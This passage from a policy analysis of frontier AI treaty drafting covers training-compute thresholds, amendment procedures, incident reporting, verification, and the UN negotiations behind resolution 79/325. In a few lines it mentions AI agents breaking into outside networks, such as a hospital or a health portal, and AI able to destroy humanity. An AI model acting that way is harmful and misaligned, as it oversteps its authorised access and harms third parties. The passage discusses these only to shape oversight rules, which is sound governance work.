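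Drafters can define AI broadly and rely on later clauses to narrow it. The Council of Europe's convention covers a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". This includes spam filters, which is acceptable in a human rights convention but makes the definition useless for identifying frontier models. The MIRI draft starts with an equally broad definition, covering systems that perform "tasks requiring cognition, planning, learning, or taking actions". MIRI acknowledges in its notes that this may be too broad and that spellcheckers should be excluded. It accepted that risk because a definition limited to today's machine learning would reward anyone who achieved the same capabilities by another method.

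A definition can also be based on what a system can do. MIRI defines superintelligence as AI so capable that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could safely test for that, and a government accused of building such a system would deny it. The draft therefore includes a presumption that unauthorised development beyond its limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". This makes the clause enforceable, but it also means that a laboratory that exceeded a limit by mistake would be accused of the most serious breach of the treaty. Delegations would disagree about whether an accused party may rebut the presumption, and who would hear its case.

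The third option is to define covered systems by the computing power used to train them, as *International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes. Computing power is a crude measure of danger, but it is the only one of the three criteria that a developer can calculate before training begins. A frontier AI treaty will probably need it, at least as a first filter.

### The training threshold

Drafters measure training in floating-point operations, or FLOP, the individual calculations a computer performs. MIRI's limits require a developer to report a training run above 10^22 FLOP before it starts. They ban runs above 10^24 and further training of an existing model above 10^23. Legislators have chosen higher thresholds and lighter consequences. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25, and California's 2025 law on frontier models begins at 10^26.

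MIRI's ban would stop the development of new frontier models but let companies keep the ones they had already trained, so the most obvious dispute is about who would be ahead when it took effect. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently second, and that Washington must be ready to threaten China's AI industry with trade restrictions to get a mutual one. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that Beijing has objected to measures that could stop it catching up. There is resistance on the American side too. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, start from the premise that AI could greatly amplify a state's power, and a reader who accepts that will see a cap on training as a cap on national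 power.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* uses its threshold to trigger audits of the model and of the developer's information security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause development "if risks are unacceptable". A government can sign this more easily because its companies may keep building. The dispute is then over what "unacceptable" means and whether an institute in one country could halt a company in another.

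The rules for counting operations need as much care as the figure itself. Developers can train with less precise arithmetic, which lets the same chip perform more operations, so the MIRI draft counts operations both as performed and as converted to a standard 16-bit format, and uses the higher total. It defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, which are the numbers the model learns. This definition covers fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not prompting. It also excludes extra computing used while a finished model works on a problem, which can make the model considerably more capable. MIRI acknowledges this gap and notes that closing it would require more invasive controls.

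### Why the numbers belong in an annex

A fixed threshold gets looser every year because developers find ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. MIRI uses a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10^26 FLOP to train would take 10^26 ÷ 3^*t* FLOP after *t* years. The second column below uses this rate, and the third uses a factor of ten for comparison.

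| Years from now | Threefold fall each year | Tenfold fall each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 10^23 |

Even at the slower rate, a rule that began at 10^25 would become ineffective, because within three years a developer could build the equivalent of a model that takes 10^26 today without crossing the threshold. The threefold rate is an average of past years, and drafters shouldn't assume it will continue.

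Progress also comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equivalent to nearly two years of average progress. A schedule that lowered the threshold automatically every January would not account for a jump like that.

The numbers in a treaty also depend on one another. MIRI leaves groups of up to 16 H100 chips, a standard Nvidia AI chip, outside monitoring. At full speed, 16 of them perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second and would need two years to reach the ban's threshold of 10^24 operations. Keeping the ban equally strict for three years at the threefold rate would require lowering the threshold to 3.7 × 10^22, which the same 16 chips could reach in 27 days. The limit on unmonitored chips would then have to fall too, and monitoring would eventually extend to small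 businesses and universities.

If these figures are in the articles, changing one usually requires a formal amendment, which each state must ratify and which binds only those that do. This could take several years, during which parties would be subject to different thresholds. An annex avoids this only if the treaty gives it a faster amendment procedure. Three existing wordings show the range.

MIRI's draft agreement lets the head of its technical body change a threshold at once "where inaction poses a security risk". The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. Either the United States or China can block approval, so if one of their companies stood to benefit from the lapse, its government would only have to wait a month. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer lets its parties adjust the limits on listed chemicals by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails,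 provided the majority includes most of the developed and most of the developing countries voting. The adjustment binds all parties after six months, with no need for ratification. A state might balk at a rule that could bind it to limits it voted against. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses a silence procedure, in which a technical change that the executive council recommends takes effect if no party objects within 90 days. A single objection sends the matter to the full conference of parties.

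The Montreal model suits frontier AI best, with two changes. Annex revisions should take effect in less than six months, and the treaty should state how far they can go without parliamentary approval, because parliaments will want to know. It could let parties vote to cut an annex threshold by up to a factor of ten in any two-year period, and require a full amendment for anything beyond that. It could also include MIRI's thirty-day emergency power, if changes made under that power stayed in force until the parties voted them down.

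### What triggers the duties on deployment

Poe Zhao, a technology analyst interviewed in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, explains that the main test for applying China's binding rules is whether a company offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. Regulators may then examine the training data and algorithms. If a treaty copied this test, a company could run its most capable model internally, or sell it only to selected businesses, without triggering the treaty's obligations.

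The American approach starts earlier. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes an executive order of June 2026 that asked for a framework under which developers give the government access to a model for up to thirty days before release. If an international agreement used the same wording, the parties would argue over what counts as a "release". OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 a restricted two-week rollout this year. If a rollout like that counts as a release, testing has to be finished before it begins. If it doesn't, thousands of people could be using an untested model.

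A trigger can also depend on what the model can do. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants an independent evaluator inside the laboratory throughout training, and he wants checkpoints to apply once a model shows specified dangerous capabilities. This would cover a model that never goes on sale. But it would put outsiders inside a company for months, and Zhao notes that current Chinese rules do not give independent evaluators such a role.

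For a treaty, the safest wording is probably "first made available to any person outside the team that trained it". It is clumsy, and companies would complain that it covers their own staff. It is meant to cover them, because an agent working on a company's internal network can already break into someone else's.

### What a state has to report

The United States and China have not yet defined what counts as an incident for their new channel. The United States first proposed covering AI-related national security incidents. That wording would let each government decide what threatens its security, and neither is likely to classify an accident at one of its own companies that way.

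The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is a better source. Governments completed it five months after Chernobyl. It requires a state to notify others "forthwith" of a release that has crossed or may cross a border and that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The duty thus depends on actual or possible effects on other states. The convention leaves notification of nuclear weapons accidents voluntary, which let the nuclear powers sign. In an AI version, covering anything that may cross a border would be too broad, because almost any model on the internet could affect another country. The clause would need a minimum threshold, such as unauthorised access to computers outside the developer's control.

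Unclear wording may already be weakening incident reporting in Europe. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the largest models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a repository of software packages, and has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty about the duty may be part of the reason. During a serious incident, a company's lawyers will also have strong reasons to read an unclear clause in a treaty's implementing law as not applying.

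MIRI's draft requires a different kind of notice, in which a party must report any training run above the monitored threshold "prior to initiation". A training run is much easier to define than an incident, though developers would ask whether a restarted run counts as a new one and who else could read their plans.

### Verification and the protection of secrets

*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that states can constrain both development and deployment in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit. Whether this is right depends a good deal on how drafters word the duties. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western experts, recommends turning governance goals into "concrete, checkable claims". Drafters could meet that standard with "no data centre on the attached list has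 run a training job above the threshold", but not with "Each Party shall ensure that training is safe". The paper describes three ways of checking, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and says they vary in maturity.

The MIRI draft relies partly on intelligence services. Its definition of "national technical means", the Cold War term for satellites and other remote sensing, also includes "cyber". In the old arms control treaties, each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means. If an AI treaty combined that promise with MIRI's definition, a government could hack a rival's data centre as a form of verification, then complain of interference when the rival fixed the vulnerability. Drafters should delete "cyber" or list the permitted methods.

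The draft needs a rule for who can stop an inspection. Under MIRI's third article, the Executive Council must approve challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspect site, by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes within twelve hours to stop it. No state has ever used that clause, so it is hard to know whether it would survive a dispute between great powers.

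The usual reason for refusing inspectors is to protect secrets. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) quote the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on the trade-off, which is that the openness needed to prove compliance can also reveal weaknesses to an adversary. The standard nuclear safeguards agreement obliges the inspecting agency to "take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets". This protects secrets only after inspectors have learned them, so it does little to reassure a company worried about leaks. The chemical weapons treaty goes further and lets the inspected state shield confidential information "not related to this Convention".

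Inspectors of AI development often have to examine what companies want to keep secret. MIRI would allow monitored training runs to use only techniques on an approved list, so inspectors would have to learn how a company trains its models, which its competitors also want to know. To enforce a limit on operations, inspectors would only need to know how many chips ran and for how long. A drafter who expects resistance over secrets should therefore prefer limits on quantity to limits on method, even though companies can more easily evade limits on quantity by using better algorithms.

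Tests of finished models allow another compromise, in which a treaty could put the threshold in a public annex and leave the test questions with the safety institutes. De Mooy points out that US export controls have long combined published thresholds with classified assessment methods, so a company knows whether the rule applies to it without learning how officials will run the test. Keeping the questions secret would also make it harder for developers to train a model to pass.

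### Constructive ambiguity

Drafters sometimes deliberately choose words that each side can read in its own way. Diplomats call this constructive ambiguity, and it can save an agreement that would otherwise fail over one sentence. When the United States and China established diplomatic relations in 1979, the English text said that the United States "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. The Chinese text used 承认, which can also mean "recognise". Both governments got their embassies, but they have argued about Taiwan ever since, and each still cites its own version.

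In frontier AI, the leading candidate for ambiguous wording is "human control". Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Xi used the phrase about AI in general this September. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, in The Straits Times, reports that Jiang wants the two governments to define "meaningful human control" together, so that they can't use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. One army might take the phrase to mean that an officer approves each strike, and another that an officer switched the system on hours earlier. Both could sign an agreement requiring human control and later accuse each other of breaking it.

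An ambiguous clause would also cause problems sooner than the ambiguity over Taiwan did, because companies release new models every few months and governments would have to decide how the wording applies to each one. Ambiguity does the least harm in text that nobody has to act on, such as a preamble or a statement of principles, and the most in a trigger, where an official has hours to decide whether to call another government.

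If delegations can't agree on a definition, they can try to agree on specific cases. A drafter could attach a list of events to the notification clause, starting with an AI agent breaking into a foreign hospital's network and the theft of a model's weights, and ask delegations to mark each as reportable or not. Events they disagree on would stay off the list until the first review. The clause would still be ambiguous, but every party would know which events it left unsettled.

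## Circulating and revising drafts

The best public record of how governments revise a text about AI comes from General Assembly resolution 79/325, which created the UN's scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The resolution isn't a treaty and contains nothing specific to frontier models. But the UN posted most of the drafts online, so readers can see which words governments gave up and roughly when. The talks took 221 days from the first consultation to adoption.

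### From first consultation to adoption

States had ordered the work in the Global Digital Compact. In November 2024 the Assembly's president asked the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, Maritza Chan Valverde and Héctor José Gómez Hernández, to co-facilitate it, according to *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025) from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Most of the dates below come from the calendar on the UN's *AI Panel and Dialogue* page.

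| Date in 2025 | Text or event | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| 17 January | First consultation | States gave general views |
| 18 and 19 February | Further consultations | Outside organisations spoke on the first day, states on the second |
| 28 February | Elements paper | States discussed it on 14 March |
| 19 March | Zero draft | Five readings, 1 April to 12 May; one session for outside organisations |
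| 15 May | Rev 1 | Three readings, 20 to 28 May |
| 4 June | Rev 2 | One consultation, on 11 June |
| 24 June | Rev 3 | Informal talks |
| 17 July | Rev 4 | Silence procedure until the next day |
| 1 August | Rev 5 | The Assembly's president sent it to states on 18 August |
| 26 August | Resolution 79/325 | The Assembly adopted it without a vote |

The UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) grouped what the co-facilitators had heard under mandate, structure and outputs, and warned that these points were not necessarily proposals for the zero draft. It listed "non-binding outputs" for the Global Dialogue on AI, but the zero draft nineteen days later left those words out. Badran (2025) pointed this out the next day in *Zero Draft for the GDC Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue on AI*, a post to an internet governance mailing list. The International Chamber of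 Commerce seems to have missed the change. Its response, ICC (2025), is a table with the draft on the left and comments on the right, and it welcomed the Dialogue's outcomes being non-binding beside a paragraph that no longer described them that way.

States proposed their edits during the readings. Most developing countries negotiated as one bloc, the Group of 77 and China, and Kenya represented them throughout, according to the G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025). Companies, academics and civil society groups could send written comments, but Rahimi-Midani complains in *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger* (2025) that they got only two sessions of a couple of hours each in eight months. After the second session, seven organisations and three individuals wrote to the co-facilitators, arguing in Derechos Digitales' *Joint Letter on the AI Panel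 and Global Dialogue* (2025) that states should not use the Dialogue to regulate AI through negotiated outcomes. ICC also wanted to keep the Dialogue out of arguments over wording. The final resolution moved in the direction they both wanted, but there is no evidence that they caused the change.

Eight readings produce more edits than one text can include, and some contradict each other. In their cover letter to Rev 2, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) explained that they had used edits from member states and added "bridging proposals" where states diverged. A bridging proposal is compromise wording meant to be tolerable to both sides, though often neither side asked for it. The co-facilitators sent Rev 2 to every mission, gave a week's notice of the only meeting on it, and announced that a silence procedure would follow soon after. Rev 2 has no brackets or country names, so a reader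 can't tell which edits came from states and which came from the co-facilitators.

The choice of panel members was probably one of the points on which they had to find a compromise. In the zero draft, the Secretary-General would appoint a committee of 20 experts and the Assembly would elect an advisory committee of 40, according to *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) by CADE, a civil society project that followed the talks. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) reports that Rev 1 merged these into a panel of 40, chosen by an appointment committee, half of it elected by states and half named by the Secretary-General. Rev 2 dropped the appointment committee and had the Secretary-General propose 40 names for the Assembly to appoint. The final resolution kept this procedure. It caused a difficulty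 in February 2026, when Ukraine objected to one Russian nominee but the Assembly voted on all 40 names together. Ukraine abstained, according to the UN (2026) meeting record.

Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), published by the human rights group on 17 June, called Rev 2 a clear regression from Rev 1 because states had taken back control of appointments. It also reports that the G77 and China could not support the draft and wanted arrangements that prioritized help for developing countries. A week later, Rev 3 offered them more by giving UN agencies a role in building AI capacity and adding open-source models to the Dialogue's topics, as Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) notes. The draft also promised a separate resolution on AI governance.

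### One day of silence

The Assembly began using silence procedures during the pandemic, when delegations could not meet, according to the Internet Society's *Global Digital Compact Rev.3* (2024). The 2020 rules gave states at least 72 hours to object, and the decision took effect if none did. Co-facilitators now also use silence to find out whether a text is finished. If no state objects, the negotiation ends, but the Assembly still has to adopt the text at a meeting.

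On Thursday 17 July 2025, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández sent Rev 4 to all missions and gave them until 1 p.m. New York time the next day. That was 1 a.m. on Saturday in Beijing, so the Chinese foreign ministry had one working day. The Iranian ministry had almost none, since Friday is the day of rest in Iran. Many delegations had presumably seen most of the wording in informal talks since Rev 3. But paragraph 8, the most disputed, had changed, and an ambassador who can't get instructions on a changed clause in time has good reason to object as a precaution.

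The co-facilitators called Rev 4 the final draft. At least one state must have objected, because Rev 5 followed two weeks later and the Assembly adopted different wording. No public document names the objectors or gives their reasons, but comparing the texts narrows down what they objected to. Apart from small edits, the adopted resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), differs from the Rev 4 text that the UN posted only in paragraphs 3 and 8.

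Paragraph 3 covers how panel members are chosen. Rev 3 required the Secretary-General to give due consideration to nominations from member states and from others. Rev 4 dropped this requirement, and the final text restored it for member states only. Rev 4 also replaced a limit of two members per nationality with a limit of two per affiliation, and the final text has both. At adoption, the G77 said it had stressed "meaningful participation in nomination processes", and Iran, according to Rahimi-Midani, wanted states to keep firm authority over the selection. The objections to paragraph 3 therefore probably came from developing countries.

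It is harder to tell who weakened paragraph 8. The G77 is an unlikely source, because it had wanted "a clear outcome for the dialogue". The United States is more plausible. When it forced the vote on the panel's members in February 2026, its delegate criticised the Dialogue as well as the panel. But the European Union also had a motive, because it wanted outside groups to keep their place in the Dialogue, and a declaration negotiated by governments would have reduced their role. Whoever objected, the outcome looks like a package in which one side won on paragraph 3 and the other on paragraph 8.

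A government that stays silent on a draft may be saving its objection for a later stage. The Assembly's president submitted the last version in his own name, and it passed without a vote, according to the UN General Assembly catalogue. The United States did not ask for a vote on it, although the UN record of the meeting shows that it requested a recorded vote that same morning on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against. Less than six months later, the United States registered a "strong objection" to the panel.

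### The Global Digital Compact's broken silences

Sweden and Zambia, the co-facilitators of the Global Digital Compact, had tried the silence procedure twice in 2024. They shared their third revision on Friday 12 July and set a deadline of 3 p.m. on Tuesday 16 July. The period included a weekend, and the Internet Society counts it as 72 hours. According to the blog post *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found* (2024), the European Union, the G77 and others broke the silence. The post calls the decision to use the procedure at that point diplomatically unwise. The last consultation on the draft had been scheduled for 3 July, but groups that together include most UN members still objected, so the co-facilitators had evidently misjudged how close they were to agreement.

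Veni Markovski of ICANN, the body that coordinates internet domain names, explained that only the passages that drew objections would reopen next, and only member states would negotiate them. This rule protects the rest of a text from renegotiation, but it also rewards states that object to many passages, because they cannot renegotiate those they leave alone.

The co-facilitators put the fourth revision under silence on 27 August and announced two days later that states had broken it again. Surasky (2024) names Syria, Iran, Russia, Venezuela, Nicaragua and India, and lists 22 paragraphs and subparagraphs that drew objections. Ten of these had not changed since the third revision, so either the same states had objected to them in July without success, or the lack of objections in July had not settled them. Two others ordered the creation of the AI panel and Dialogue and the appointment of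 co-facilitators to design them, so resolution 79/325 depended on the outcome of this dispute.

Surasky judges that most of the objections were political rather than technical. The six states also wanted the Compact to prohibit "unilateral coercive measures", the usual UN term for sanctions imposed without the Security Council. Surasky sees this as an attempt to weaken the process. Such a demand is hard to resolve through better drafting because the dispute is about American and European sanctions.

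The Assembly still adopted the Compact on 22 September 2024, despite a last-minute Russian amendment reported in the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024). CEPA's *UN Avoids Surrendering the Internet to Russia and China for Now* reports that Russia and Argentina then dissociated themselves from it. States had broken the silence on both drafts of the Compact, and almost certainly did so on the AI resolution. The Assembly adopted both texts anyway, the Compact 24 days after its second broken silence was announced and the AI resolution 39 days after the deadline on its draft. With only these two cases to go on, a chair should expect the first silence to fail and allow at least a month afterwards to reach adoption. A failed silence is still useful, because objectors have to put their objections to particular paragraphs in writing.

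### How paragraph 8 lost its declaration

The main argument in drafting 79/325 was over what the Dialogue should lead to. From Rev 2 onwards, paragraph 8 specified the intended outcome, which kept changing. The review mentioned in the table is the Assembly's high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, due in the session that opens in September 2027.

| Draft | What would follow the Dialogue | Who would run the work |
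|---|---|---|
| Zero draft | Only a summary | The Dialogue's co-chairs |
| Rev 1 | A declaration for the Assembly to adopt when the Dialogue met in New York | The Dialogue's co-chairs, in informal consultations |
| Rev 2 | A "substantive chapter on AI governance" in the review | Not specified |
| Rev 3 | "a Resolution on AI governance", adopted before the review | Two new co-facilitators, in consultations |
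| Rev 4 | "a declaration", as an input to the review | The review's co-facilitators, in negotiations |
| Final text | "common understandings", as an input to the review | The co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue, in consultations |

Rev 3, in the version the UN posted, was the high point. It would have given states that wanted rules on frontier AI a date by which the Assembly had to adopt a resolution, and a text into which they could try to write a mandate for treaty talks. A resolution had opened such talks on cybercrime. According to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025), the planned resolution proved contentious.

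The co-facilitators replaced "resolution" with "declaration", giving up the guarantee that the Assembly would adopt the result. They also dropped the phrase "to be adopted prior to" the review, so the declaration would only feed into the review. But they made the process more demanding by replacing Rev 3's "consultations", in which the people in charge can listen and then write the text, with "intergovernmental negotiations", in which governments expect to settle the wording themselves. A government that did not want any agreed text on AI had nearly as much reason to dislike Rev 4 as Rev 3.

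The final text went back to "consultations" and removed the declaration. In Rev 4, the declaration would have expressed "common understandings". The resolution keeps only the understandings, and the co-chairs could meet that requirement with a few paragraphs, an annex to a summary or perhaps an oral report.

The people in charge also changed. Under Rev 4, the diplomats running the 2027 review would have negotiated the declaration and could have carried its wording directly into the review's outcome. The co-chairs of a two-day Dialogue, who replaced them, can only pass on their result and can't make anyone use it.

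Companies and civil society also lost the chance to endorse the declaration. Rev 4 would have left it "open to the endorsement of all relevant stakeholders", while under the final text the co-chairs only take their contributions into account beforehand. This was a loss for frontier AI, because developers' endorsements would have shown which terms they could accept.

Two words that favour a stronger result, "intergovernmental" and "agree", stayed in the text. States can't easily show that they have agreed on something without writing it down, so a government that wants a text in 2027 can argue that paragraph 8 requires one. Its opponents will answer that the Assembly considered a declaration and took it out, and both sides can cite the published drafts.

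### The Geneva summary and the 2027 consultations

The Dialogue's first meeting, in Geneva in July 2026, brought together more than 3,000 people, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). Aneja and Gupta point out in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) that the United States stayed away or on the margins. The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, had consulted since January and received written suggestions, more than half of them from Asia and Africa. The meeting ended in a co-chairs' summary rather than a negotiated text.

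A co-chairs' summary is the chairs' own account of a discussion. Delegations don't negotiate it, so none can block it and none has to stand by it afterwards. Under Rev 1, the co-chairs would have drafted it in consultation with states and outside organisations, but the resolution leaves that out. The Geneva summary describes "emerging areas of convergence", including closing the gaps between countries in access to AI and protecting children. These are best read as the co-chairs' impression of the discussion, because few of the governments that spoke had to say what they would accept as an obligation.

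The summary still matters because, under paragraph 8, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue are to take it into account. A government that thinks the summary misrepresents the discussion should send a correction with proposed wording now, before the co-chairs draw on it.

The second Dialogue meets in New York in May 2027. If its co-chairs start consulting in January, they will have about eight months before the session with the review opens, roughly as long as the talks on 79/325 took. The consultations also fall within the year that Guterres gave states for a framework on AI risks. They are the only talks scheduled at the UN in which all governments are supposed to agree on something about AI governance, so a sponsor of that framework should use them. But the resolution doesn't say how the co-chairs should establish agreement or what happens if one state refuses. If the consultations fail,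 the easiest alternative is to issue another summary.

The co-chairs should choose narrow subjects. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) proposed six outcomes for the first two Dialogues, including a global framework for evaluating frontier AI and a declaration on information integrity, but six is too many for eight months. The United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026) describes a February meeting of diplomats, companies and experts where participants called the lack of shared definitions of harm, safety thresholds and evaluation methods a major gap. An agreed definition of a serious AI incident would help fill that gap, and the United States and China also need one for their own channel.

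The consultations also work under an exclusion of military AI that widened from draft to draft. Rev 2, posted by the UN, mentioned the non-military domain only when describing the Compact. Rev 3 applied the limit to the resolution, and Rev 4 extended it to everything the panel and the Dialogue do. The final wording excludes "artificial intelligence for military purposes". This broad exclusion could take whole models out of the discussion. The 2027 co-chairs can't change the resolution, but they can ask governments to agree that a general-purpose model stays within scope whoever buys it.

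### Rules for circulating a draft

A chair should keep paragraph numbers fixed between revisions. When the Compact's co-facilitators split paragraph 27 in two, the clause on internet shutdowns moved from 28(d) to 29(d), and Surasky had to list old and new numbers side by side. UN drafters usually avoid this by labelling an inserted paragraph "27 bis" and writing "[deleted]" where one has been removed. Versions need stable names for the same reason. The UN's *Letter from the President of the General Assembly* (2025) page is the only public trace of Rev 5. It also links to a file labelled A/79/L.109, but the Assembly adopted A/79/L.118, and the page doesn't explain the difference.

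Each revision should go out in two copies, one clean and one showing every change since the last version. The file name of Rev 5 ends in "clean", which suggests that delegations also had a marked copy, but the public did not get one. Without a marked copy, outsiders have to compare drafts by hand and can miss changes. CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) compared Rev 4 with Rev 3 point by point and reported the new limit on affiliations, but not that the duty to consider states' nominations had been deleted from the same paragraph. A short list of deletions at the top of the cover letter would prevent this. Without one, readers of a frontier AI draft could similarly miss the deletion of "developed or" from an incident clause.

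The secretariat also needs to record where each change came from. The simplest way is a table showing the old wording, the new wording, and the state or group that proposed it, with a separate label for the chair's own bridging proposals. Delegations should see the names so that they know whom to talk to. The public version can leave them out, because a government can more easily drop a demand that was never publicly attributed to it. Labelling the chair's proposals matters most, because delegations that mistake one for another state's demand will bargain against a position that nobody holds.

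Every draft should be published on the day delegations receive it. The third revision of the Global Digital Compact was not, unlike the earlier ones, as Derechos Digitales' *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024) complained. Withholding it achieved little, because a copy leaked and the Internet Society's *Global Digital Compact Rev.3 Matrix* (2024) analysed the text before the silence period expired. After states broke silence, the chair could at least have published the numbers of the reopened paragraphs. Markovski had to pass them on by email, without knowing what the objections were.

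A treaty's defined terms should be translated early, though most of the draft can wait. The published versions of the AI resolution are in English, which is tolerable for a text that mainly sets up meetings. But delegations that draft a treaty only in English may agree on a word that has no equivalent in the treaty's other languages. Even "common understandings" could change in meaning, because a Chinese translator could use 共识, which also means "consensus" and sounds like a firmer result than the Assembly agreed to. The secretariat should therefore circulate a glossary of the main terms in all the treaty's languages with the zero draft, and translate the full text once the revisions have become small.

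How much notice delegations get before discussing a draft should depend on what changed. The Assembly's rules normally require only that delegations receive a proposal by the day before they discuss it, which suits a routine resolution. For the AI resolution, states had thirteen days between the zero draft and its first reading, five for Rev 1 and seven for Rev 2. Diplomats at the United Nations Foundation meeting asked for predictable consultation cycles and for hybrid formats that let officials in capitals take part. For a frontier AI text, two weeks is reasonable for a first draft and one week for a revision. A revision that changes a number in an annex should get longer, because a ministry has to ask engineers what the new figure would mean.

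A silence procedure should last at least three full working days in every capital, and the chair should use it only for clauses that delegations have already discussed in their current form. Rev 4 of the AI resolution would have met neither condition.

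## Negotiating from a bracketed or rolling draft

The co-facilitators of the AI resolution chose which edits to keep and circulated clean drafts. In treaty talks, states often refuse to give a chair that much control. Instead, they bracket the text they dispute and then try to remove the brackets one by one.

### How brackets work

In the earlier incident clause, some brackets enclosed a single phrase to keep or delete, and others enclosed rival alternatives side by side. Brackets can also be nested. In "[within [seven] [thirty] days]", delegations disagree about the number, and at least one doesn't want a time limit. A delegation can bracket an entire article, which makes everything inside it provisional, including words nobody disputes. If it prefers to have no article, it can ask the secretariat to list "no text" as an option, which gives omission the same standing as the other alternatives.

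Brackets alone don't show whether "[the Secretariat] [all other Parties]" is a choice between the two or could include both, so a careful secretariat labels rival versions "Alt 1" and "Alt 2". A bracket also doesn't show whether a government would leave the talks over the wording or its lawyer only wants a day to check it.

### One clause after three speakers

Suppose a chair opens with this clause, which is invented:

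> Each Party shall notify the Secretariat at least thirty days before a training run above the threshold in Annex A begins in its territory.

A state with several large developers would prefer "should". It also wants to give notice only when a run starts, because a month's warning could tell competitors what its companies are planning. A state that imports its AI asks for ninety days, notice to every party and a description of the developer's safety measures. A state whose developers are trying to catch up won't accept any duty to give notice while other countries restrict its purchases of chips. It brackets the whole article, asks for "no text" as an option, and proposes a condition in case the article survives. The secretariat then puts this on the screen:

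> [Each Party [shall] [should] notify [the Secretariat] [all other Parties] [at least [thirty] [ninety] days before] [when] a training run above the threshold in Annex A begins in its territory [, and describe the developer's safety measures] [, provided that it has fair access to advanced chips].] [No text.]

The sentence now has twelve pairs of brackets. Delegations can choose either verb, either recipient and any of three timings, and can keep or drop each of the two endings. That makes 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 48 versions, plus the option of omitting the clause.

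To clean it, the chair asks what each delegation is worried about. The state with large developers fears leaks, and it can live with "shall" and thirty days if the notice goes only to the Secretariat, in confidence. The importing state gives up ninety days and direct notice in return for a regular report. Its point about safety measures moves to the article on testing, and the condition about chips moves to the article on technical assistance. This leaves:

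> [Each Party shall notify the Secretariat, in confidence, at least thirty days before a training run above the threshold in Annex A begins in its territory. The Secretariat shall inform all Parties every six months how many such notices it has received.] [No text.]

The last two pairs of brackets remain because the state that is catching up is withholding its agreement to the article until it sees what it gets on chips, so better wording won't remove them. The chair would mark the words inside them as agreed *ad referendum*, meaning that delegates accept them subject to confirmation from their capitals. The chair would also link the article to the one on assistance as a package. Once delegations settle the package, they can remove the remaining brackets in seconds.

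### How long a draft takes to clear

If delegations settle a bracket every ten minutes, they can settle 900 in 25 six-hour days. A treaty draft can easily have that many. The drafts of the nuclear test ban treaty and the International Criminal Court's statute each had more than a thousand. The invented clause has twelve pairs of brackets, so 75 clauses like it would take all 25 days.

The estimate assumes that nobody adds a bracket. At this pace, delegations clear 36 brackets a day, so if they also add *a* brackets a day, they need 900 ÷ (36 − *a*) days.

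| New brackets added each day | Days needed to clear 900 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25 |
| 12 | 37.5 |
| 24 | 75 |
| 30 | 150 |
| 36 or more | Never |

An average of ten minutes is also optimistic, because a few brackets take up most of the time. If 855 of the 900 took five minutes each and the other 45 took three hours each, delegations would need about 206 hours, or 34 days, and would spend two-thirds of that time on those 45. Large meetings are slower still. The weapons convention discussed below has 128 parties, and if each spoke for three minutes on one bracket, the discussion would take longer than a six-hour day.

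A chair can send clauses to small groups that meet in parallel, which multiplies the hours available for negotiation. But a delegation of two people can attend only two groups at once, and most countries that would import frontier models send small delegations.

### What brackets are good for, and how states abuse them

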